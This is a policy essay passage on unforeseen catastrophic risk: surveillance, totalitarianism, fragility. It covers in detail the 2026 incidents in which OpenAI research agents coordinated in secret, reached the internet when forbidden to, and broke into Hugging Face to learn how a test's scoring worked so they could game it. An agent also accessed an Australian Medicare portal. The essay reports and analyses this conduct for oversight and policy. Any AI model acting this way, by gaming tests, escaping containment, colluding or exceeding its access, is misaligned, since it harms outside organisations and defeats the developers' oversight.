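Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder. He would start with biotechnology, by tracking important materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, making suppliers verify their customers and protecting whistleblowers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that fewer people would need their own synthesis machines. These measures depend on somebody already suspecting that the danger will come from biology. Bostrom says they would cover only some of the possible dangers, and that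 fundamental changes in policing and global governance may be the only general protection.

A commenter objected that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* wrongly accuses Bostrom of offering a single remedy for everything. The commenter is right that Bostrom discusses the drawbacks and leaves the overall decision open. But the essay is also partly right, because Bostrom claims that the two powers would cover most vulnerabilities, and he gives much less attention to finding a different defence against each vulnerability.

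### Surveillance without knowing what to look for

Even if a surveillance system records everything, its operators must decide what counts as suspicious. Bostrom recognises part of this problem when he writes that interception would depend on how visible the preparations are, how long they take and whether officers can distinguish them from activities they want to allow. In his nuclear example, officers who did not know how the weapon was made would see someone connecting a battery to a piece of metal and have no reason to intervene. Similarly, recording every refrigerator that contained CFCs would not have revealed the danger to the ozone layer.

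Surveillance is therefore a form of generic capacity. Once somebody had recognised the danger, officials could set the software to search for signs of it and perhaps go back through old recordings. That might prevent a second attack, or the first if an honest scientist reported the discovery before anyone misused it. If a single attack could destroy civilisation, the system would offer no protection unless somebody understood the invention and told the authorities before that attack.

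Even for a known danger, the system would have to be very accurate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide, and a system that stopped 99% of them would miss 80. If any one of them could destroy the world, the system could miss no more than about 1 in 11,500 to have an even chance of stopping them all. If its software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would also have to examine 800,000 false alarms a day. They could reduce that number by describing the forbidden act more precisely, but they could not do this for an unforeseen danger.

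### Caplan and the danger of lasting totalitarianism

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treats the remedy itself as a catastrophic risk. In a draft quoted in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he asks whether the major totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He sees succession as their central problem. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China relaxed its controls after Mao died. A regime with free rivals must let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, and what they learn can destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders isolated.

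Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country is left. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much the case for world government depends on p, the chance that any one invention is a black ball. If humanity made 1,000 inventions in that time and p were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one black ball would be 9.5%. On Caplan's figures, even a world government that removed all of that risk would add more than it removed, if one counts the two outcomes as equally bad. If p were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 63% and a world government could remove more risk than it added, but nobody knows which value of p is closer to the truth.

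*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates the risk lower than Caplan does because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps. It would first have to dominate much of the world and then make its rule permanent. This is a reason to doubt that lasting totalitarianism will arise by itself, but a strong world government would already have taken the first step. The institution Bostrom proposes is narrower than a full world government because it would need authority only over the most dangerous disputes. It would still need enough force to overcome any state, and countries might have no way to stop it from extending its authority.

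People would also find it harder to escape mistakes, because they can leave a badly governed country but could not leave a world government, as the law professor Ilya Somin argues in Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*. According to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book that includes Caplan's chapter, Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, though in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. Subjects who fear punishment have little reason to report bad news, as the cover-up at Sverdlovsk suggests.

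In reply to this kind of criticism, Bostrom argues that a surveillance project designed carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one that governments would otherwise rush through in a crisis. That could be true, but it assumes that governments would keep the careful design when the crisis came.

### Collapse without a black ball

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilisation could collapse without inventing anything that is dangerous by itself. New technologies depend on older ones and on each other, so a failure in one can spread. If a system needs all its parts and they fail independently, its chance of failure is one minus the product of each part's chance of working. If each part has a 1% chance of failing in a year, a system with 20 parts has an 18% chance of failing that year, and a system with 100 parts has a 63% chance.

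A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. Modern farms depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers that thousands of others also use. Companies may not know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one damaged factory.

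Manheim expects companies to spend too little on preventing such failures, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, while its collapse may damage many others. Engineers build backups for the faults they expect, and these backups are usually nearly identical to the original, without the variety that Jebari wanted in safety barriers. Ecosystems are often more resilient because different species can do the same job.

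Manheim predicts that if technology develops indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause total collapse becomes almost certain. This holds only if people cannot return to simpler systems, failures are rare enough for dangerous complexity to build up unnoticed, and failures spread or happen together. He finds these conditions plausible but thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. The pigment shortage supports only part of his argument, since it revealed a hidden dependence but mainly limited the choice of car colours.

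Preventive policing would not reduce this risk, because nobody intends the collapse. Manheim agrees with Bostrom that global governance and limits on technology could help, but he prioritizes research that makes systems more robust. Making systems robust requires less foresight than surveillance does, since an engineer can add a second supplier without knowing what might put the first out of business.

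### Building protection first

Bostrom also supports differential technological development, a principle he proposed in 2002. Governments and researchers would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, it is better for the protective technologies to come first, such as a vaccine before the disease. His examples of protective work include outbreak monitoring and better air filters.

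Bostrom admits that the principle makes little sense if every ball's colour is a complete surprise. He therefore changes the metaphor by giving the balls textures, which offer some clue to their colours before anyone draws them. For example, a new way to enrich uranium would seem dangerous in advance, while a new refrigerant would not. He also warns that the principle will not be enough if attack is permanently easier than defence.

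Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put more faith in defence in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his approach "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to develop technologies for clean indoor air, secure software and local energy, which make it easier for people to protect themselves without handing power to a central authority. Many of these would help against dangers that nobody has identified, and they do not require governments to watch everyone.

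In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin nevertheless considered a standing power over AI, in case making companies legally liable for harm proved insufficient. Large AI computers would contain chips that let them keep running only if several international bodies gave their approval every week. By withholding approval, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. This power would be far less intrusive than freedom tags, because it would control a few large facilities rather than every person. But its designers would have to know in advance that the danger will come from large computers.

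Protective technology can also create new dangers. In 1930 CFCs were the safer refrigerants, so a government that promoted protective technology would probably have accelerated them.

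## The AI agent incidents of 2026

Bostrom and Buterin considered which powers governments should have before a dangerous invention appears. Governments had few powers over AI in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, for example by writing and running code. Researchers had warned for years that such programs might act outside their instructions, but nobody seems to have planned for the form this took, so the danger was unforeseen in the way that a new virus from a familiar family is.

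### From the first signs to the public reports

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that this did not improve their scores,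 because the real program was simpler than the agents assumed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents have caused, and testing later resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
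| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government about a separate intrusion |

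Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. The agents took some private data, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers, and nobody was hurt.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a government portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later.

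Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

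### What people had foreseen

According to KQED, Hugging Face wrote on the day it disclosed the attack that the incident matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. Researchers had also long seen AI systems cheat. In its account, OpenAI describes a program from about ten years ago that played a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

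The cooperation was harder to foresee. Agents with different tasks found one another and divided up the work, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the incident "absolutely wild" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and wrote that it might be the last major warning shot.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, did not quite cover this danger. The 2025 version sets thresholds for three capabilities: helping people to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. Safeguards are also required during development only if the model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until September 2026. The policy mentions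 models that undermine safeguards or work alone for long periods, but only as subjects for further research. It therefore barely addressed a model below the Critical level that OpenAI never meant to release.

The wording of OpenAI's policy had already caused a dispute in February. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model with a High cybersecurity rating without the protections the policy required against a model going rogue. OpenAI replied that the policy required those protections only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Five months later, OpenAI's agents worked for days on an attack without anyone having ordered it.

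OpenAI had tools that might have stopped the attack, but did not use them on the tests where the models were most dangerous. It found afterwards that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. It also calculated that its present system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made these estimates itself, with hindsight, so they may be too favourable. Neither tool depends on anyone having imagined 700 cooperating agents. The monitoring system is meant to detect any plan that falls outside an agent's task.

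In late May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages, but the managers who handled the July outage either did not know this or did not understand that it was a warning sign. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, fixed it and let the tests resume.

### Who had to report it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It requires developers of these models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York and Illinois have since passed laws that define these incidents the same way. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets the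 deadlines.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State of New York | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | European AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

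At a hearing on 10 August, a California emergency official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena explain why this view is at least arguable. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury, or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack perhaps met some of these conditions, but probably not all.

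SB 53's drafters had anticipated this kind of event. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of mass harm, and it lists a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight as one way such harm could occur. That describes the attack on Hugging Face well, but the law did not cover the attack because the damage was too small, even though a warning is most useful before the damage is done.

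An earlier reporting trigger would have mattered more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI published its part in the attack a day after discovering it, two weeks before a 15-day deadline would have expired. If the law had required a report on any forbidden internet access by an agent, and the 15 days had run from late May, California would have received the report by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack. It is doubtful that anyone there would have acted on it, because OpenAI's own managers did not grasp what their colleagues had seen, and the law requires little more than a date and a short description.

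The European rules are somewhat better suited to surprises. A company can send an incomplete first report and fill in the gaps later, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarizes the duty as reporting what is known. The report should also include relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the attack. But the rules apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they more clearly cover GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, than the research model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the investigators' report, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Commission also could not fine companies under these rules until 2 August 2026.

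None of these rules required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. They direct a company to report to its own regulator, so a victim in another country depends on the company or that regulator to pass the news on.

### Proposals to widen the duty

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, after eight members of Congress had called the dangers it addressed hypothetical. It would have required yearly outside audits, a way to shut models down, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. But an incident would have counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, a condition similar to the one in SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. The audits might have helped more, because an auditor who found that OpenAI was not monitoring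 its riskiest tests could have objected without predicting what the agents would do.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover agents that secretly cooperate inside their own developer's systems, which is how the July attack began. Governments responded similarly to Covid-19 by adding clusters of respiratory disease to the health rules on notification.

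Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report an event on what the government could learn from it. Companies would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety measures. A regulator could change the categories as people came to understand each kind of incident. Most events could have relaxed deadlines, and companies could combine reports and remove identifying details. This fits unforeseen dangers much better than a list of harms does, though companies would have to judge what was unexpected. Officials who apply the health rules make a similar judgment, and when researchers tested them, the officials tended to report too much.

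Critics of new duties make two main objections. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the first as an evidence dilemma, in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late rules leave people exposed. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by making companies supply evidence, but it produced none in the largest incident of its first year.

The second objection is that the rules would burden small developers without addressing the cause of the attack. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that large companies can afford audits and compliance staff more easily than their rivals, and that none of the proposed laws deals with how to build a secure test environment. It quotes the security researcher Dan Guido, who called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". He is right that better engineering would probably have prevented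 this incident, but legislators can't specify the engineering that would prevent the next one. The cost objection is stronger against compulsory audits than against incident reports, which can be a page long.

### Disclosure without a duty

Supporters of voluntary action can cite OpenAI, which quickly disclosed its role, invited outside investigators and published a long technical report, all without a legal order. As a result, the public learned far more than SB 53 would have required OpenAI to disclose.

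OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of what agents had done. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI confined the researchers to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.

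Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators in the United States, by contrast, do not need an airline's goodwill to get access to the wreckage. METR now wants companies to track AI agent incidents systematically and to let independent researchers with access to the models and training data lead or review the investigation of the worst ones.

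When OpenAI disclosed its role in July, Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack and was looking for its source, so OpenAI would have risked a great deal by staying silent. The company seems to have faced less outside pressure in the Australian case, and it took longer to disclose. Two cases prove little, and OpenAI may have needed the time to work out what the agent had done. But governments are also slower to report an outbreak that nobody else has noticed.

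### Pauses and the White House accord

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, two days after the reports came out. In September, after another agent had reached an outside chatbot during training, the company said it would also pause most other training and testing of its most capable models, and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards.

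A pause is a good response to a danger that nobody yet understands, because it works whatever the cause turns out to be. But if one company pauses alone, its competitors can catch up, which is the prisoners' dilemma again. On 4 September, Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint limit on the pace of development, with outside verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such an agreement could reduce each company's risk of losing ground by pausing, though the companies would still have to agree on what should trigger a pause.

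OpenAI has since adopted a useful trigger of its own. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to stop the activity, even if they have not identified the danger. Stopping a test for a few hours does little harm, so the company can tolerate many false alarms. Tolerating them would be much harder if each one shut down a product that millions of people use.

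On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these depends on listing the dangers in advance. An auditor could check whether monitors run on every test and whether a worried employee's report reaches senior managers, the two things that went wrong at OpenAI. But the accord has no legal force and applies only to the companies that signed it.

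### Plans for an AI emergency

Several researchers had proposed emergency plans before 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examined whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, foreign theft of a powerful model, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. The first is close to what happened in July 2026. The paper treated it as a matter for the federal government, but the security staff of two companies responded first.

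In the same year, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, argued that Britain lacked a proper system for reporting AI incidents. It compared AI with aviation, where investigators collect reports of accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. It wanted the government to start by collecting reports of incidents in its own use of AI, and to build a central team that could spot new kinds of failure. Such a team would be useful against unforeseen dangers, because an event that seems trivial to one company may seem more serious to a team that has seen similar events elsewhere.

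RAND's 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* divided the response to such incidents into detection, escalation and containment. It called for governments and developers to agree in advance on warning signs and on who should contact whom. At OpenAI, a team detected the problem in May, but nobody escalated it properly, and containment failed in July. RAND had therefore identified the right stages without knowing how an incident would unfold.

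These proposals resemble all-hazards planning, since they specify contacts, powers and tasks more than the causes of an emergency. Their weakness is that they mostly assume someone will recognise the emergency. OpenAI's managers had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, but in early July they did not realise that they had an incident.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but he said the two governments were still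 setting it up.

The most obvious use would be to prevent a misunderstanding. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government could reassure the other in such a case. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Had the target been Chinese, Washington might truthfully have denied any knowledge for the first week.

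Neither the US nor China has published a definition of an incident or named the officials who will respond to one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that the channel could cover any agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An event like the one in July would have met Triolo's criterion but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it can only warn the other about incidents it knows of. Current US state laws would not reliably give the federal government that information.

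Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

Governments went further after Chernobyl. A reactor there, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires a state to give notice of a nuclear accident, and the other sets out how states can ask for and offer help. The first treaty took effect a month later, because only three states had to accept it.

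Under the notification treaty, whether a state must report an accident depends partly on the accident's effects. A state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. It does not need to know the cause before giving the first warning. The treaty has no penalties, and states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

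The US–China announcement came only eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began, but in mid-November, four months after the attack, the channel still had no public rules. The comparison with Chernobyl is somewhat unfair, because that accident did vastly more harm and the negotiators of 1986 had advantages. Swedish workers could detect the radiation from more than a thousand kilometres away, whereas the victim of an AI agent may not be able to tell where the agent came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency also already existed, and its experts had completed voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in 1984 and 1985.

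Those guidelines followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which frightened many people but did little harm outside the plant. The July attack was probably more like that accident than like Chernobyl. Governments did not agree on binding rules after Three Mile Island, but negotiators had the guidelines to start from after Chernobyl. American and Chinese officials could do similar work now by agreeing on a definition, a list of contacts and a form for a first warning. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. But a channel between those two countries would not have helped Australia. Under a rule like the 1986 one, Australia could have expected to hear from Washington as soon as American officials knew.
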